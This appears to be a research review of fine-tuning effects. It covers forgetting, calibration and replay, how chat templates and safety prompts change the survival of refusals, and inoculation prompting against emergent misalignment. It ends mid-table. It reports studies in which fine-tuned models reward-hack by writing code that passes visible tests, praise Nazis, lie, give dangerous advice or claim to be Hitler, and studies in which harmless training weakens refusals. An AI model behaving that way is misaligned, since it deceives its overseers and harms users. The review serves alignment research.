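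The evidence that the penalty reduces forgetting is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as the distance between the new and original weights, which their penalty directly reduces. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such distances predict lost abilities much less well than changes in the model's answers do. Utama and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the penalty can protect an ability.

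### Confidence on unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether continued blank-filling prevents this in the smaller RoBERTa model. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ predictions into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

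$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It makes another 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times5+0.4\times10=7$ points.

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's error at filling blanks was between 2.7 and 7.5 points on seven collections of text when the usual 15% of words were hidden. It rose only to between 4.3 and 10.1 points when half the words were hidden.

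He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with a classifier head on three tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, recognising duplicate questions and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. They tested each fine-tuned model on new examples from the same source and on a similar dataset from elsewhere. For example, they tested the duplicate-question model on pairs of sentences from Twitter. Each cell of the table gives the calibration error on familiar data, then on unfamiliar data.

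| Training | Implication | Duplicates | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head alone | 2.21 / 4.06 | 2.44 / 10.09 | 1.38 / 8.80 |
| With a penalty for moving the weights | 1.71 / 0.87 | 1.25 / 8.01 | 1.29 / 8.21 |
| With blank-filling on the task's own text | 0.67 / 1.26 | 0.57 / 6.49 | 0.91 / 7.64 |
| With blank-filling on Wikipedia text | 1.09 / 1.20 | 0.91 / 1.27 | 1.94 / 5.23 |

In the last row, the training target for each hidden word was the original model's full set of probabilities, which makes the extra loss a KL divergence. For duplicates, switching from the task's own text to Wikipedia cut the error on Twitter from 6.49 to 2.86, and using the original model's probabilities cut it further, to 1.27. For continuations, switching the text did not change the error on unfamiliar data, and all of the improvement came from the new targets.

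Accuracy on familiar data stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as long. The Wikipedia version made calibration worse on familiar continuations, raising the error from 1.38 to 1.94.

The evidence that fine-tuning destroys good calibration comes from unfamiliar text. On familiar data, the fine-tuned classifiers had lower calibration errors than RoBERTa did at filling blanks, though these are different tasks. The clearest sign of damage is that the duplicate-question model's average confidence rose to nearly 100% on Wikipedia passages, which have nothing to do with its task. He et al. chose the settings for blank-filling using validation data from the unfamiliar sources, which may have made the method look better than it would in practice.

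All these models used a classifier head, so continuing the pretraining task can help without a matching prompt.

### Replaying ordinary web text

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) measured lost abilities directly in larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each on 1,000 examples of one of five tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. Although LoRA kept the trained parameters below 0.5% of the model's size, the models lost an average of 15.4 points on six general tests. The largest model's score fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's starting score.

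Qwen's training data is not public, so they replayed pages from an open collection of web text, which they call approximate replay. They also added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to the new task's prompts:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ is the fine-tuned one. The table shows averages over the four models. The gain is the increase in a score, initially about 81, that measures how closely answers match reference answers.

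| Replay examples per task example | Penalty ($\beta$) | Points lost on general tests | Gain on the new task | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 1× |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1× |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1× |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 2× |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2× |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 2× |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4× |

With three replay examples for every task example and a weak penalty, forgetting fell more than sevenfold and the models learned the new tasks just as well. One replay example per task example gave most of the benefit for half the compute, while seven did no better than three. Stronger penalties eliminated forgetting but prevented much of the learning, as one would expect from a penalty that applies to the new task.

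The protection was weaker in the largest model, which still lost 3.8 points at the setting that cut forgetting sevenfold. Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, based on early tests with the three-billion-parameter version. A lower rate might have caused less forgetting to begin with, leaving less for replay to prevent. It was also hard to detect whether replay impaired learning on the new tasks, since even ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by only 2.5 points.

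### Replaying text the model writes itself

A language model can also generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues tested this on their two-million-parameter model, which had forgotten each arithmetic or sorting task as it learned the next. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting, without any stored data.

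A chat model is harder to sample from because it learned to answer users, not to write their questions. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the start-of-text marker, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested its science and general knowledge. They compared two ways of using the replay text, ordinary next-word prediction and a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text. Unlike Riemer and colleagues' penalty, this one doesn't directly restrict the model's answers to the new task.

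On text the original model generated, next-word prediction and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average, but next-word prediction is noisier. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, and fine-tuning has not changed this. When the replay text contains "Paris", the slope of the next-word loss with respect to the score for "Paris" is $0.7-1=-0.3$, so training pushes that score up. When the text contains "Lyon", the slope is 0.7, so training pushes the score for "Paris" down. These pushes average to zero, since $0.7\times(-0.3)+0.3\times0.7=0$, but each one still moves the model. The KL penalty compares the full distributions of the original and fine-tuned models, which are identical here, so its slope is always zero.

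Next-word prediction on text from another source also teaches the model that source's patterns. Marek and colleagues tried this with OLMo 3's public pretraining data. Next-word prediction on this text made Llama forget more than fine-tuning with no replay did. The KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting, whether it was applied to the OLMo text or to Llama's own.

These results conflict with Riemer and colleagues' in two ways. Next-word prediction on outside text greatly reduced forgetting in Qwen but increased it in Llama, possibly because Qwen would otherwise have forgotten much more under their training settings, so even imperfect replay helped overall. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text but found it too repetitive to make a meaningful difference. Marek and colleagues may have got more varied text by starting from only the opening marker, but neither experiment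 tests this.

Replay can also fail because the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million parameters. They trained models of this size on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve only by losing some English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models did not reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Some developers now train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could affect models in use.

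When a model has spare capacity, replay can shorten training. A low learning rate reduces forgetting without replay, but it needs proportionally more steps. Marek and colleagues used replay to train at a high rate while keeping forgetting low. By default, their replay batches were a quarter the size of the new-task batches, a much smaller share than Riemer and colleagues used. However, most of the experiments by Marek's team used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Llama test used a model with a billion or more.

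### How the effects compare with those of the prompt

The best available figures for prompt format come from Utama and colleagues' tests of resistance to a shortcut. Models fine-tuned with a classifier head scored 10 to 25 points lower than the original model with a prompt. Fine-tuning with a prompt instead closed 22% of that gap on HANS, 11% on PAWS and 2% on the Scramble Test. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, one replay example per task example prevented about 65% of the loss on general tests, and the best setting that did not impair learning prevented 87%.

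These percentages are only a rough guide. Utama and colleagues trained all the weights of RoBERTa and tested an ability close to the new task, while Riemer and colleagues used LoRA on much larger chat models and tested general abilities. Replaying web text might do little to preserve a skill as specific as resisting a shortcut.

Comparisons within single studies also favour direct protection. Utama and colleagues' weight penalty protected RoBERTa more than the choice of format did. Kazemi and colleagues' queries already matched T5's pretraining format, but mixing in span corruption still recovered some lost facts.

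A prompt adds almost no compute, while replay at the rates Riemer and colleagues tested at least doubles it. A developer can use both, but it is unclear whether their benefits add up. PET tested the extra loss only with a prompt, and He and colleagues tested it only with a classifier head. Training the same model with a prompt and with a classifier head, each with and without the extra loss, to the same accuracy on the new task would show how much a matching prompt still helps when replay is used.

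## Does the training template decide how much safety behaviour survives?

The training template strongly affects how much safety behaviour survives, though it is not the only influence. In the clearest experiment, on a Llama 2 chat model, researchers fine-tuned copies with different templates and tested each copy under several of them. Under each chat template, the least safe copy was the one fine-tuned with that template.

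Chat models learn to refuse after pretraining, from conversations in a chat template, which uses special markers to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A new task could therefore match the format in which the model learned refusals by using the chat template rather than span corruption. Developers may also add a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe, before the user's message. Meta used one to teach Llama 2-Chat some of its refusals. The model wrote safe answers with the prompt, and Meta then trained it to give those answers without the prompt.

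### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. They trained two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the rate more. Mixing in up to 1,000 examples of safe responses lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20%.

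Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that a developer would have had no reason to train these models on Alpaca. When they repeated the Llama experiment, the model's win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 83% to 26%. But they also found weaker refusals after training on data that did improve the models.

Later work confirms the effect, but its size varies widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 3.2 and Mistral models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different random seeds. Harmful answers became substantially more common in every case. In one case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions reduced its safety much less,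 which fits the evidence that models forget less when trained on text to which they already assign high probability.

*SafeSeek* (2026) reports smaller losses in newer models. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 89.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 100% to 97.6% in Qwen3 8B. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) still reports substantial losses in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma model after LoRA training on school mathematics.

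Freezing the model doesn't guarantee that refusals survive either. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared methods that train few parameters and found no consistent overall effect on safety. One soft-prompt method weakened safety in all 11 harm categories tested and another in seven, while LoRA improved it in six.

### Training without the safety prompt

Qi and colleagues used the same template for training and testing, which is the usual practice. Lyu and colleagues varied the two separately. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, using five templates:

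- plain text, with only "Question:" and "Answer:" as labels
- plain text with a generic instruction to complete the request
- the chat markers alone
- the chat markers with the generic instruction
- the chat markers with the safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2.

They trained the model three times with each template, for six passes through the data, and then tested it under all five templates. To measure safety, they wrote 400 direct harmful requests in categories where fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate under the three chat templates, and then accuracy on new mathematics problems with the safety prompt in place.

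| Training template | Tested with chat markers alone | Tested with generic instruction | Tested with safety prompt | Mathematics, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 9.42% | 0.42% | 23.76% |
| Plain text, generic instruction | 4.92% | 11.00% | 0.08% | 23.98% |
| Chat markers alone | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% | 30.00% |
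| Chat markers, generic instruction | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% | 21.76% |
| Chat markers, safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% | 33.51% |

Under each of the three test templates, the least safe model was the one trained with that same template. Training and testing with the safety prompt raised the attack success rate from 0 to 18.08%, compared with 11.00% when the prompt was left out of both. The model trained with the safety prompt was safer when Lyu and colleagues tested it without the prompt, with an attack success rate of 6.83%.

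Lyu and colleagues recommend "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which means leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it when people use the model. When they trained a model this way with only the chat markers, attacks succeeded 1.08% of the time. Its accuracy in mathematics was 30.00%, so it kept 87% of the improvement it would have made by training with the safety prompt.

Stopping training early worked less well than the recommended strategy. When the templates matched, mathematics performance and the attack success rate generally rose together, so stopping earlier meant losing some of the new skill. With the recommended strategy, the attack success rate stayed low throughout training.

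Using different templates for training and testing does not always preserve safety. After training with the chat markers alone, testing with the generic instruction raised the attack success rate to 20.50%. Training with Llama's safety prompt and testing with a different safety prompt also left the model noticeably less safe.

The same comparison on other models and data gave the following attack success rates. All tests used the safety prompt. Training without the safety prompt used only the chat markers.

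| Model and training data | Before | Trained with safety prompt | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, school mathematics | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, medical conversations | 1.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 2 7B, general reasoning | 0.75% | 21.50% | 2.50% |

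Leaving the safety prompt out of training helped in every case, but Mistral's rate of unsafe responses was still four times the original. Training Mistral on plain text instead gave a rate of 5.75%, though its mathematics score was about two points lower.

Adding examples of safe responses to the training data is a more familiar remedy. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 of them to the mathematics problems, which lowered the attack success rate on direct requests to between 0 and 3.5% under every combination of chat templates. But the examples worked less well on 100 requests that began like a school mathematics problem and ended by asking for something harmful. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on these requests from 0 to 38%, and adding the safety examples lowered it only to 12%. With the safety prompt only in testing, the rate was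 5% without the examples and 4% with them.

The strategy has drawbacks. Accuracy in mathematics was 3.5 points lower than with matched templates, and about 10 points lower when training used plain text or the generic instruction. The developer must control the prompt when people use the model, which is impossible once the weights are public. A safety prompt can also make a model less helpful, which is why Meta later stopped using Llama 2's safety prompt by default.

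### Does this contradict the case for matching pretraining?

These results don't directly contradict the case for matching pretraining, which concerns how much fine-tuning disturbs a model's abilities in general. Lyu and colleagues measured one behaviour that depends heavily on the prompt and did not test whether the templates affected unrelated abilities, such as recalling facts.

As the kernel theory suggested, a matching format may both reduce the initial error and increase the overlap with old behaviours in that format. Those behaviours could include refusals.

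The overlap probably matters because every training example shows the model answering a request. If the safety prompt comes before each example, the model learns to comply after that prompt, which previously made it more likely to refuse. If training omits the prompt, the model associates it less strongly with complying. This resembles the idea that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its input. Lyu and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of why the strategy works.

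The size of the initial error might still contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model solved 20.32% of the mathematics problems with the chat markers alone but only 6.52% with the safety prompt, so it had more to learn when training included the prompt. With the generic instruction, however, it started at 20.62%, almost the same as with the chat markers alone, yet its attack success rate under matched templates rose to 46.42%, compared with 11.00% for the chat markers alone.

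### Templates in distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving out the chat markers altogether protects refusals. They distilled larger teacher models into three small chat models, the students, using LoRA and about 11,400 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the reference answers. One version of the training text had each model's usual chat markers, and the other had none.

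The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Answer quality is the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, measured with the chat template and averaged over four sets of ordinary instructions.

| Student and training format | SORRY-Bench, tested as chat | SORRY-Bench, tested as plain text | HarmBench, tested as chat | Answer quality |
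|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, before | 26.7% | 35.2% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Plain text | 27.4% | 50.6% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Chat | 30.9% | 54.4% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| **Gemma 2 2B**, before | 16.0% | 19.9% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Plain text | 19.2% | 41.0% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Chat | 51.4% | 71.5% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B**, before | 36.3% | 44.9% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Plain text | 34.9% | 57.7% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
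| Chat | 41.0% | 54.1% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students as chat models, those trained on plain text were safer in all three families, but they had also learned less. Their answer quality improved by only 53% as much as with chat training for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 23% for Qwen. Successful attacks on HarmBench rose by 64%, 34% and 1% as much, respectively. By that measure, plain text reduced the damage more than the benefit only for Qwen. The SORRY-Bench results are more favourable, with plain text causing at most 15% as much damage as chat training in any family.

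Plain-text training also did more harm when the model was tested in plain text. On SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate of Gemma's plain-text-trained student rose by 3 points when tested as chat and by 21 points when tested as plain text. So some of the apparent protection came from testing the students in a format they had not trained on. However, the damage also extended beyond the training format, as Gemma's chat-trained student lost even more safety when tested as plain text than as chat.

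Mixing the formats worked well for Llama. With half the examples in each format, answer quality was 28.6, close to the 29.0 from chat training alone. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone. For Gemma, the same mixture kept most of the quality improvement, but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, more than twice the original rate.

Budathoki and colleagues measured each student's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had linked this direction to whether a model refuses. After plain-text training, it had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original. After chat training, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. They used chat prompts for these measurements, so the results don't show whether plain-text training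 also preserved the direction for plain text.

They attribute the damage mainly to the student's template rather than the teacher's, but their results suggest that the combination matters. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% with chat markers for both teacher and student, 18.3% with markers for the student alone, and 16.9% with markers for the teacher alone. This comparison measured only safety, so the rates may be lower with mismatched templates because those students learned less. The damage can also occur without a teacher, since ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template raised Gemma's rate to 53.2%.

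### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Two theories try to explain why harmless training affects refusals so much. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the idea that safe behaviour depends on a few sensitive directions among the model's weights. They measure the loss of safety as the fall in the log probability of ideal safe responses. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, this is approximately

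$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix, $F$, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's probabilities for those responses. Most directions have almost no effect, so you might expect training on an unrelated task to miss the few that have a large one.

Springer and colleagues show how training can reach them anyway. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, then after a short training time $t$,

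$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

The term $-t\,g$ is movement in the initial direction, and the next term is the bend in the path as the gradient changes. Even if the initial direction avoids the sensitive weights, the bend can still change them.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and safety depends only on $a$. Let the new task's loss be $-b-ab$. At first, training changes only $b$, which grows roughly in proportion to the training time $t$. But once $b$ is above 0, raising $a$ also reduces the loss, so $a$ grows roughly as $t^2/2$. The drop in safety is proportional to $a^2$, and therefore to $t^4$, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times larger. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

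The fourth-power law applies only early in training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive weights. The proof also assumes that the model starts out ideally safe, though Springer and colleagues say a weaker assumption is enough. Their experiments confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions but did not test the law, because measuring the bend in a large model takes too much computation.

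They did test how much harm different datasets caused. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to 520 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
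| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The selected Alpaca examples came from a method that uses gradients to find harmless data likely to weaken safety. Training on them damaged Llama's safety much more than training on random examples when all the weights were updated, but not with LoRA. Llama also stayed as safe as before when trained with LoRA on the summaries or the mathematics. So harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals, even though the paper describes the loss as inevitable under its conditions.

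Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each model's weights had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, but not the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. Calculating the score requires the weight change from a finished training run, so developers can't use it to predict damage before training.

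Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that recognising them no longer leads it to refuse. In their experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety, so conflicting examples can't be the main cause.

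They agree that safety depends on few directions, but found that safety training made the model about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then increased the sensitivity of one component in the last layer by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

Guo and colleagues traced refusals through the model by converting its internal vectors after each layer into word predictions. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed many of the refusals rather than erased them. A safety prompt might restore refusals in a similar way, unless training has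 already taught the model to comply after that prompt.

### Safety after reasoning training

Many recent models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can also affect refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second rise could be due to chance. When they also counted unsafe content in the reasoning, the rate rose clearly at all four model sizes, by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. A model's safety can therefore depend on whether its reasoning mode is on, even without further training.

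They then compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that start from the same pretrained model, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. The final rate was 3.9% for the instruction version and 7.6% for the reasoning version. The two versions also differ in their training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause of the higher rate.

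Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, by doing the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues recommend. They trained it with a safety prompt and tested it without one, because people who download an open model may not use the prompt. They used 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding the model for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the others. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%.

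The two strategies are compatible because whether a safety prompt belongs in training depends on the behaviour that follows it in the examples. Lyu and colleagues trained on harmless tasks, so a safety prompt in training would have been followed only by compliance. Latif and colleagues used the prompt to get more safe answers from the model, then rewarded those answers so that the model would also give them without the prompt. Meta had taught Llama 2-Chat some of its refusals in much the same way.

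The evidence for this restoration comes from a single training run, and the same AI model judged the responses in both training and testing. Latif and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the safety prompt, but they did test that of a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. Without the penalty, the same training lowered the rate only to 13.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

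## Can a training prompt limit how far an unwanted behaviour spreads?

A training prompt can limit how far an unwanted behaviour spreads, but the behaviour often returns when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Most experiments in the previous section used harmless training data. In the experiments in this section, the training examples show something the developer doesn't want, such as code with security holes, often alongside something the developer does want.

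### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. Some of the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the test prompts resembled coding tasks.

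In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. The model gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of open-ended questions after training on the unexplained code, and to 0.2% after training on the requested code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

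### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting applies this idea deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a prompt requesting or describing the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

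Tan and colleagues first tested training prompts on school mathematics problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. With a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

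They then tested emergent misalignment, using the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and on odd artistic preferences such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on. For insecure code, a specific description of the faulty code also worked. A meaningless string did not work, nor did a placebo prompt that was worded much like the specific one but didn't mention the errors.

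A later replication, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, used three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts lowered misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos.

### Why the prompt might help

The proposed mechanism is that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a way to measure this. For a question $x$ and a training answer $y$, it compares the original model's probability of the answer with and without the request for the trait:

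$$A(x,y)=\log p_0(y\mid x,\text{request})-\log p_0(y\mid x,\text{neutral prompt})$$

Suppose the model gives a short piece of insecure code a probability of 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.1 when the prompt requests it. Then $A=\ln 100\approx 4.6$. The loss on the code falls by the same amount, from 6.9 to 2.3, so training has less to correct.

Tan and colleagues found some direct support for this. They taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish. Training with the prompt "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as training with an explicit request for Spanish. A similar test with "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capitals, worked less well.

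Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly different prompts elicited an unwanted behaviour before training, then how well each prompt worked as an inoculation. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits the theory less well, because none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding problems before training, yet several worked as inoculations. The prompts may have made cheating more likely, but not enough to be observed, or the model may have learned to associate them with cheating early in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, favour an explanation like the second, in which the model quickly learns to show the trait after the prompt and so does not need to learn to show it generally.

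A researcher who worked on the method suggests another possibility in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, an online post about both papers. The prompt may make the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat. If the prompt makes a model cheat 95% of the time and only half the training answers involve cheating, training would lower that rate.

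### Training on tasks where models cheat

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the intended task. Wichers and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on programs written to pass one visible test and fail others. When the training prompt included a request for such programs, known as an inoculation prompt, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

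Unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much worse. So did Lyu and colleagues' strategy of adding a safety prompt only after training. That strategy does nothing to discourage the model from learning to cheat from the training examples.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's experiments, where models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When Anthropic instead fine-tuned a model on finished attempts whose prompts had been rewritten, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks.

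In a separate experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models inoculated this way scored almost the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. It also trained a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this belief, even under adversarial questioning, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment. So changing what a model says it believes about cheating doesn't have the same effect as changing the prompt used while it learns to cheat.

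Realistic cheating can be harder to inoculate against in supervised fine-tuning. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, nearly every prompt failed to cleanly reduce the misalignment caused by training on a dataset of realistic reward hacks. The one that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt used to generate the data.

### The behaviour can return

Inoculation leaves much of the unwanted behaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which some answers about personal preferences matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests that used the data's distinctive answer format. They also trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a prompt, but the rate was nearly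 100% when the training prompt was present.

Other prompts could also make the models claim to be Hitler. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered it. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the claim in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that shared wording only partly predicts which prompts trigger the behaviour, and that prompts are more likely to trigger it if they produce internal activations like those of the training prompt.

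This problem also arose when Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when only 20% was insecure code, a prompt asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate to 22.3%. Standard tests can therefore miss misalignment that remains after inoculation or mixing.

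Training on the model's own answers sometimes helps. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated or closely resembled the training prompt. Each model learned from examples whose prompts asked for wrong trivia answers or insecure code for a class.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
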